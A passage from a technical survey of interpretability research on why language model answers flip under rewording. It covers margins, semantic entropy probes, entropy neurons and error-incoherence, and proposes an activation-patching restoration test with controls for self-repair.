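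Many models favor certain letters, and the experiment also tests whether this preference causes flips by competing with the content of the options. For example, a preference for "A" might compete with the content of the option now at "C". Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter preference and removed it from the probabilities. If this competition caused most flips, they should have become much rarer. The flip rate hardly changed, although the changing answers no longer favored the same letters as strongly. But combining each order with its reverse eliminated about a third of the flips.

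This is evidence against a general letter preference as the main cause, but the correction used a single average preference for each model and benchmark, so it would not have removed a preference that varied from question to question.

### Flips that start from a large margin

An AUC measures how well the margin ranks answers, not how many flips start far from a tie. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report a flip that started far from a tie. They asked MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images, yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. "Yes" led by 8.75 logits for "Is there pleural effusion?", but "No" led by 0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", a shift of more than 9 logits.

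One internal feature was inactive in the first wording and strongly active in the second. Removing the difference in this feature restored the original answer and brought the margin back to 2.0, recovering 28% of the shift. Changing randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average. The feature therefore contributed to the flip, but most of the shift had other causes.

This signal might also help predict flips, since it changed in only 3 of 30 pairs of wordings that received the same answer. To show that it does, the researchers would need to report how often it changed in pairs whose answers flipped, but they describe only one such pair in detail.

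On 158 questions, rewording moved MedGemma's margin by 1.63 logits on average and flipped 14.6% of the answers. If the shifts are normally distributed around zero, that average implies a standard deviation of about 2. If the original margins are also spread evenly from 0 to 5, about half of the flips will start from a margin above 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, almost none would. This calculation is rough, since real margins aren't spread evenly, but it shows why the margin can predict compression flips very well and rewording flips less well.

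*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) kept only examples in which the chosen option led by at least 10 percentage points, because small rounding differences between GPUs had changed answers that were nearly tied. If two options share all the probability, the smallest allowed lead is 55% to 45%, a margin of only 0.2 logits. This rule removes answers that rounding error could easily flip, but a rewording could still flip many of the answers that remain.

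#### Uncertainty without a direction

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, studied newer models, including GPT-5.5. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before each question and sampled 20 answers with this text and 20 without it. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 2.1 percentage points overall. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 26.2 points after a correction for sampling noise, and on others it rose.

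The researchers measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of right answers without the added text. Uncertainty is highest when the model is right half the time. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66, but it fell to 0.21 when they used separate samples to measure the two. Uncertainty had almost no relation to whether the added text helped or hurt.

Noise can easily inflate the first figure. If a model is right half the time and the added text has no effect, two sets of 20 answers will still typically differ by about 16 points in accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, they will differ by about 7. Answers to uncertain questions therefore appear to change more even when the text has no effect. Using separate samples removes the noise that the two measurements share, but doesn't by itself remove this tendency.

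The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, and ambiguous questions were not affected more than others. An answer's fragility in this experiment seems to depend on how the model responds to the question, so it makes sense to look for a signal inside the model.

### Probes for varied answers

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states, such as the residual stream at the last token. To predict which questions will receive varied answers, the researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the hidden state h for each one. The researcher also samples several answers to each question and labels it according to whether they varied. Training then finds a vector w and a constant b that make this formula fit the labels:

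predicted probability of varied answers = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If the formula also works on new questions, the hidden state contains information about variation in the answers, but the model may not use that information.

"Warsaw" and "It's Warsaw" should count as the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping sampled answers that imply each other. If p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, then

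semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean "Warsaw", 0.69 when five mean "Warsaw" and five mean "London", and 1.61 when the ten are split evenly among five cities.

Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute because it requires many samples for every question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples by 41% on average with a Bayesian estimate. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states, so no sampling is needed after training. The hidden states predicted semantic entropy better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The probes also detected false answers on new datasets better than probes trained on accuracy.

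*SEReDeEP* (2025), which applies the probes to models that answer from retrieved documents, puts their loss of precision at about 10%. *ShED-HD* (2025) notes that the probes predict only whether semantic entropy is high or low.

For one-word answers, even a perfect probe for semantic entropy would add little information beyond the margin, because the entropy can be calculated from the model's final scores. With two candidates at temperature 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a semantic entropy of 0.69 and a margin of 4 gives 0.09. The probe could be more useful for long responses, where no single margin determines the answer.

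#### Conflict or ignorance?

*DYNAMICQA* (2024) proposes semantic entropy as an estimate of conflict within a model's memory, because sampling at a high temperature should bring out the different answers the model has memorized.

But semantic entropy doesn't distinguish such a conflict from a guess. A model that has strongly memorized both "Warsaw" and "London" and one that has memorized neither could each answer "Warsaw" five times and "London" five times. If the second model guessed among five cities, its semantic entropy would be higher. Very high semantic entropy may therefore be a better sign of ignorance than of a conflict between two strongly memorized answers.

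#### When the wording changes

A probe is useful for predicting flips only if its output is stable across wordings. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction associated with honesty in models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. Replacing individual words was enough to cause this drop in every model tested.

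The result shows that near-perfect performance on one set of wordings is weak evidence that a probe will work on others, so a probe for flips should be tested on both new questions and new wordings. Semantic entropy probes may not fail in the same way, because this direction measures honesty rather than uncertainty.

### Signals of conflict

A signal specific to conflict should be strong when memory and the prompt strongly support different answers, and weak when memory does not strongly support any answer. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) looks for such a signal by comparing the entropy of the next-token probabilities with and without a passage of context. If the passage agrees with the model's memory, it should resemble text the model could have generated. Both entropies should then lie within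 some distance β of the model's usual value, so they should differ by at most 2β. A larger difference would suggest a conflict.

The signal can miss a conflict. If a false passage moves a model from 90% probability on "Warsaw" to 90% on "London", with the remaining probability spread equally in both cases, the entropy stays the same. The signal can also appear without a conflict. If a model gives five cities equal probability because it hasn't learned which is right, and a passage names one, the entropy will fall sharply even though the passage contradicts nothing in the model's memory.

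#### Entropy neurons

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) studied entropy neurons, which are individual MLP units that change how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens but only moderately affect the tokens' ranking. Their output lies mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix barely converts into logits. It can still increase the residual stream's norm, which causes the final normalization to shrink every other contribution.

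Entropy neurons shrink the margin without changing its sign, so flips across samples become more common. They are therefore unlikely to directly cause flips under greedy decoding unless they also affect the ranking.

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether these neurons restrain copying. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and replaced each neuron's activity with its average over the dataset. In five models, this changed the type of answer (memorized, copied or neither) on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. In three of the models, the effect was still larger than that of at least 98% of randomly chosen sets of neurons.

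| Model | "Neither" became copied: entropy neurons | Random neurons | Memorized became copied: entropy neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The percentages are shares of the answers that were originally "neither" or memorized. In four models, removing the neurons' normal activity turned some invalid answers into copied ones. But only Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B changed memorized answers to copied ones more often than they did under the random control. The neurons may reduce copying in general without determining whether a model copies or recalls an answer.

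The results also depended heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, a value three standard deviations above the average changed the source of 99.5% of answers, while the average itself changed only 0.5%. An intervention this strong is poor evidence about what the neurons do on ordinary prompts.

The knob direction described earlier may be a better candidate for predicting flips, since a position near its threshold might indicate a fragile answer even when the final margin is large. But neither entropy neurons nor the proposed conflict signals have been shown to predict flips under rewording better than the margin does.

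### How much of the error is inconsistency

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured inconsistency on a larger scale. They divided a model's errors into bias, which is the error of its average behavior, and variance, which is how much its individual answers differ from that average:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and the model is right with probability p. The bias is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 1 − p.

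| Right answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence | Chance that only one of two answers is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

The model in the top row has higher error-incoherence than the one below it but switches between right and wrong answers less often. The top-row model rarely makes errors, and nearly all of them differ from its usual answer. Error-incoherence is therefore not a flip rate, and it can rise as a model improves.

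For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on log-probabilities, but other versions gave similar patterns. They collected at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. On GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so the variance on those benchmarks reflects both sampling and prompting.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Difficulty can't fully explain this, even though harder questions usually require longer reasoning, because among responses to the same question, the longer ones had higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. This fits the earlier observation that long responses give a model more chances to choose a different token and continue along another path.

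Incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest MMLU questions but tended to rise on the hardest, although the rise was noisy. On hard questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error.

Averaging E independent responses divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Tests with o4-mini confirmed this. In the middle row of the table, averaging ten responses would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.025 and error-incoherence from 50% to 9%.

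These results show how variable the errors are but don't identify the mechanism that produces them. Hägele and colleagues state that they did not investigate mechanisms. A model could fall in the middle row because recall and copying are evenly matched, or because it is guessing between two unfamiliar answers.

### Conflict and weak evidence at the same margin

A researcher could test whether conflict improves the prediction by comparing flip rates between conflict questions and weak-evidence questions with the same margin, as proposed earlier. The two groups should use the same prompt format and similar kinds of facts. Otherwise, a difference in flip rates might come from a false statement in the prompt or from the prompt's length.

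The researcher would estimate the support for each answer before rewording and use the smaller of the two amounts as a conflict score. In the earlier invented examples, this score is 7.8 for case A and 0.3 for case B, although both have a margin of 0.2. The question is then whether the score improves this prediction:

log-odds of a flip = β₀ + β₁ × margin + β₂ × conflict score

A positive β₂ would mean conflict makes flips more likely at the same margin. The improvement should also appear on questions and wordings not used to fit the formula.

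Matching the groups on the margin from a single wording could give a misleading result. Suppose conflict questions usually have margins around 3 and weak-evidence questions around 0.5. If a conflict question has a margin of 0.2 under one wording, that margin is probably unusually low for the question and will tend to rise under the next wording. The researcher should therefore average the margin over several wordings, match the groups on that average and count flips on new wordings.

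The experiment doesn't need to be very large. If conflict questions flipped 30% of the time and weak-evidence questions 20%, about 290 questions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many questions per group.

The researcher should also record how far each rewording moves the margin. If conflict questions flip more often because their margins move further, that would match the two-mechanism model. Even if the two groups flip equally often, conflict may still explain why some questions have small margins.

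## How to test whether competition caused a flip

To show that a shift between rival mechanisms caused a particular flip, a researcher has to undo that shift while the model processes the reworded prompt and see whether the original answer returns. A measure of conflict isn't enough, because it could predict flips without showing what caused any one of them. This restoration test is a form of activation patching, but it is stricter than most because the researcher chooses the two mechanisms in advance and changes each one only by the amount that the rewording changed it.

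### The restoration test

The test starts from a question that receives different answers under two wordings with greedy decoding.

1. Identify both mechanisms on data that contains none of the flips. Prompts with nothing to copy can reveal the components that carry recall. Prompts about invented products, which the model can't have memorized, can reveal those that carry copying.
2. Run the original prompt and record the margin, along with each mechanism's contribution to it.
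3. Reword the prompt and confirm that the answer flips.
4. Measure how much each contribution changed. Use the same normalization factor for both runs, so that a change of scale doesn't look like a change in strength.
5. Run the reworded prompt again with one mechanism's outputs set back to their original values. Let all later layers recompute, and check whether the original answer returns.

Step 1 uses separate data to prevent a circular result. If a researcher chose heads because restoring them reversed certain flips, a test of those heads on the same flips would be bound to succeed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) took a strict approach to a similar problem in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They chose candidate components from the model's weights alone and fixed the list before running any intervention.

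Restoring outputs only at the last position avoids having to match tokens between prompts of different lengths, a problem that may have affected Han and colleagues' patching.

The invented numbers below are for two rewordings of one iPhone prompt. Both rewordings flip the answer from "Apple" to "Google" and produce the same final margin.

| | Original | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|---|
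| Recall, in favor of "Apple" | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Copying, in favor of "Google" | 5.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| All other components, in favor of "Apple" | 0.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Margin of "Apple" over "Google" | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Margin after restoring copying | | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Margin after restoring recall | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin after restoring both | | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Under rewording A, restoring copying brings "Apple" back and recovers 1.3 of the 1.5 logits that the margin lost, so the rise in copying caused this flip. Under rewording B, the answer stays "Google" even after the researcher restores both mechanisms, because most of the change came from other components.

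Competition still matters under rewording B, because without any copying the original margin would have been 6.1, too large for the change in the other components to reverse. Competition therefore produced the near-tie in both cases, but a shift between the competing mechanisms reversed it only under rewording A. A researcher can check the cause of the near-tie separately by replacing the copying components' outputs with their outputs on a similar prompt that has nothing to copy.

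The researcher can also run the test in reverse by inserting the reworded prompt's copying outputs into the original run. With rewording A, the margin would become 6.0 − 6.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the answer would flip to "Google". *PatchLens* treats a successful patch as evidence that the inserted state was enough to produce the behavior in that context. The reverse patch would show that the change in copying was enough to flip the answer, while the restoration shows that the flip depended on that change.

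### Three controls

Some flips reverse after almost any intervention, especially if the new answer leads only slightly. The researcher therefore also needs to restore random sets of components. These sets should match the mechanism being tested in number of components, in depth and in how far their outputs moved between the two wordings.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a careful version of this control to study backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, in how much damage removal caused and in how far removal moved the output. But a restoration test shouldn't match the sets by their effect on the margin, because a random set that moved the margin as far as the real mechanism, in the same direction, would reverse the same flips by definition.

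*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching in unrelated states. If a state from a question about rivers reverses the iPhone flip as often as the original state does, the reversal probably doesn't depend on the information in the original state.

The second control uses flips on prompts without conflict. These prompts should have the same margins as the conflict prompts, before and after rewording, because an answer that trails by 0.1 is easier to restore than one that trails by 2. The researcher restores the same components in both groups. If the flips reverse equally often, the components may carry the effects of wording in general, whether or not two mechanisms oppose each other.

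The third control checks whether the model could normally produce the restored state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push internal states outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also change the output through computations that the model doesn't normally perform.

A restoration test inserts outputs from an ordinary run, so each output is natural by itself. But combining the original copying signal with everything else from the reworded prompt may be unnatural, so the researcher should also check the states in later layers.

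*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, includes a check of this kind. It records a component's outputs on ordinary prompts, calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measures how far a patched output a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single number, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. By default, the library flags outputs with D above 2, which is too strict for a long vector. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers before the model converts them into a residual stream update. If these numbers follow a normal distribution, an ordinary output has a D of about √64, or 8. A better rule would flag only outputs with a higher D than, say, 95% of outputs from untouched runs.

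Passing this check doesn't rule out every artifact. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching only some directions of a state can succeed through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is. Restoring a head's whole output should reduce the risk, but it is less precise.

### The figure to report

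The main result should be the share of flips reversed beyond the control rate:

excess reversal = share reversed by restoring the mechanism − share reversed by the control

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restoring copying reverses 120 of 200 flips and restoring matched random components reverses 30. The shares are 60% and 15%, so the excess is 45 percentage points. Treating the two shares as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37 to 53 points. The researcher should report the excess over the no-conflict group separately, because that control tests something different.

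The researcher should plan one restoration attempt for each flip. If they instead try every layer and count success at any of them, as Han and colleagues apparently did, the control needs the same number of attempts. Reporting how much of the margin's shift the restoration recovers is also useful, since a flip can reverse after a tiny recovery or persist after a large one.

The excess is an average, so it can't show whether competition caused each individual flip. For a single flip, the evidence is how much of the shift the restoration recovers compared with restoring many matched random sets on the same prompt.

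### When later layers compensate

Ablating the copying heads to see whether "Apple" returns can be hard to interpret, because later components may respond to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs from other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's original top answer. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering that answer's logit, also lowered it less.

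*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so a researcher can't correct for it by adding a fixed percentage.

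Gong and colleagues give an example in which removing attention heads greatly understates their contribution. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three main heads that promote "Mary" lowers its margin over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

Gong and colleagues looked for the backups by removing the main heads and measuring how much each remaining head's importance grew. Ranking the heads by this growth identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The same procedure could help in step 1 of the restoration test, where a researcher might otherwise overlook part of a mechanism.

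Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. On this account, self-repair is not a reaction to damage. They varied the signal gradually in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably, and straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths fairly well. Most of these components opposed the signal, but 16 reinforced it.

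This is good evidence for constant opposition in that task, but the researchers had selected components linked to words such as "true" and "false". In the Mary and John task with GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the rule, so some backups may respond differently.

If later components cancel a constant fraction of copying's contribution, restoring copying measures its net effect correctly. For example, if a rewording raises copying's direct contribution by 1.3 logits and later components cancel 70% of the rise, the margin falls by 0.39. Restoring copying then raises the margin by 0.39, because the cancellation shrinks along with copying's contribution. Direct logit attribution alone would overstate the effect of copying by more than a factor of three, as would a restoration that held the later components at their reworded values.

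Normalization is less of a concern for flips. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% to it in their own experiments. But the final normalization never changes the sign of the margin, so it can't restore an answer by itself.

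#### Corrections in ordinary runs

Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. As they increased a layer's output up to double its normal size, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

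A restoration test in these models should therefore measure the effect on the final margin, not just on the next few layers. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so its compensation results may not apply to newer models.

### Why zero is an arbitrary value

Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero-ablation in particular, because it tends to change the size of the residual stream the most.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to see how extreme an ablation is. They place each intervention on a scale defined by a pair of prompts. Applied to two wordings of a question, the position of any inserted value v is

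λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's two natural values, and Δ is the reworded value minus the original. The original value is at +1, the reworded value is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 under the original wording (λ = +1) and 6 under the new one (λ = −1). Zero activity is then at λ = 5. Restoration would move the neuron from −1 to +1, but zero-ablation moves it from −1 to +5, three times as far in the same direction. If the original answer returned, the cause could be the size of the change rather than the removal of the rewording's effect. If the activities were 4.9 and 5.1 instead, zero would be at λ = 50.

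This could help explain why zeroing one MLP block reversed so many of the flips in Han and colleagues' study. Replacing a component's output with its average is usually less extreme than zeroing it, but the average can also lie far outside the range between the pair's two natural values if those values are close together.

### Heads that serve several mechanisms

Restoring a whole head restores everything it contributes, so if the head does both recall and copying, the answer may return without showing which of the two caused the flip. Besides L24H5, Campregher and colleagues found a second head in Pythia-6.9B, L18H10, that favored recall for some categories of answer and copying for others. Its effect averaged 0.00 over the whole dataset. In GPT-2, the answer's category affected the heads' contributions far more than the subject's category did.

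A researcher should therefore identify the mechanisms on questions with the same kind of answer as the flips. When the mechanisms share a head, a researcher may be able to restore only what the head takes from "Google" or only what it takes from "iPhone" by tracing its contributions to their source tokens, as Chughtai and colleagues did. This works less well if earlier layers have mixed information from the two tokens.

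### Controlling an answer and explaining a flip

An intervention on a component can change the answer even if that component had nothing to do with the natural flip. Under rewording B in the invented example, copying rose by only 0.2, from 5.2 to 5.4, and restoring it to 5.2 did not bring "Apple" back. But reducing copying to 4.5 would give a margin of 5.9 − 4.5 − 1.1 = 0.3, and the model would answer "Apple" again, even though the change in copying did not cause the flip.

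The head-scaling experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Ortu and colleagues provide this kind of control, and so do Yang and colleagues' repairs, which scale up task heads. An intervention can explain a flip only if it stays within the change that the rewording produced.

Scaling may also exaggerate a head's normal influence. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they amplified a layer beyond twice its normal output, the next layer became less able to correct for it. A large enough scaling factor might therefore overwhelm corrections that would cancel most of an ordinary change.

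### What the main studies tested

The table shows which parts of the restoration test each study included. "Natural flips" are flips that occur without any intervention on the model's internal states.

| Study | Rival mechanisms identified | Margin measured | Natural flips studied | Flip reversed by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Not reported per prompt | No | No; scaling forced answers |
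| Ortu and colleagues | Yes | Not reported per prompt | No | No; scaling forced answers |
| Campregher and colleagues | Yes | Not reported per prompt | Yes, as totals | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Partly: competing tasks | No | Failures that depend on the prompt | Some failures, by scaling task heads |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Partly: "yes" and "no" heads | No | Yes, when asked again | Fewer flips after masking |
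| Liu and Chu | No | No | Yes, as an inconsistency score | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Some, by patching |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No | Yes, across framings | Some, by swapping states |
| Yuan and colleagues | No | In one example | Yes, from rounding | Mostly prevented by FP32 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | One feature, no rival | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one detailed case |

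None of these studies carried out the whole test. Some identified recall and copying but did not try to reverse natural flips. Others reversed natural flips without identifying two rival mechanisms and measuring how the rewording changed each one. Sadanandan and Behzadan came closest in method, by undoing a rewording's effect on one feature, but they described only one flip in detail.

Campregher and colleagues' prompts would be practical for the full test. Starting the false statement with "Consider" flipped many of GPT-2 small's answers from the copied one to the memorized one. Earlier work had already found that heads L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 promote the copied answer most, while L10H7 and L11H10 suppress it. Every version of the prompt that keeps the plain unfinished sentence ends with the same words, so restoring the heads' outputs at the last position would be straightforward.

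If "Consider" works by weakening copying, restoring the four copying heads should bring back "Google" more often than restoring matched random heads. If it works by strengthening suppression, restoring L10H7 and L11H10 should have that effect instead. A researcher would need to reselect the heads on half of the facts and test them on the other half, then use the original margins to count how many of the reversed flips had started from a near-tie.
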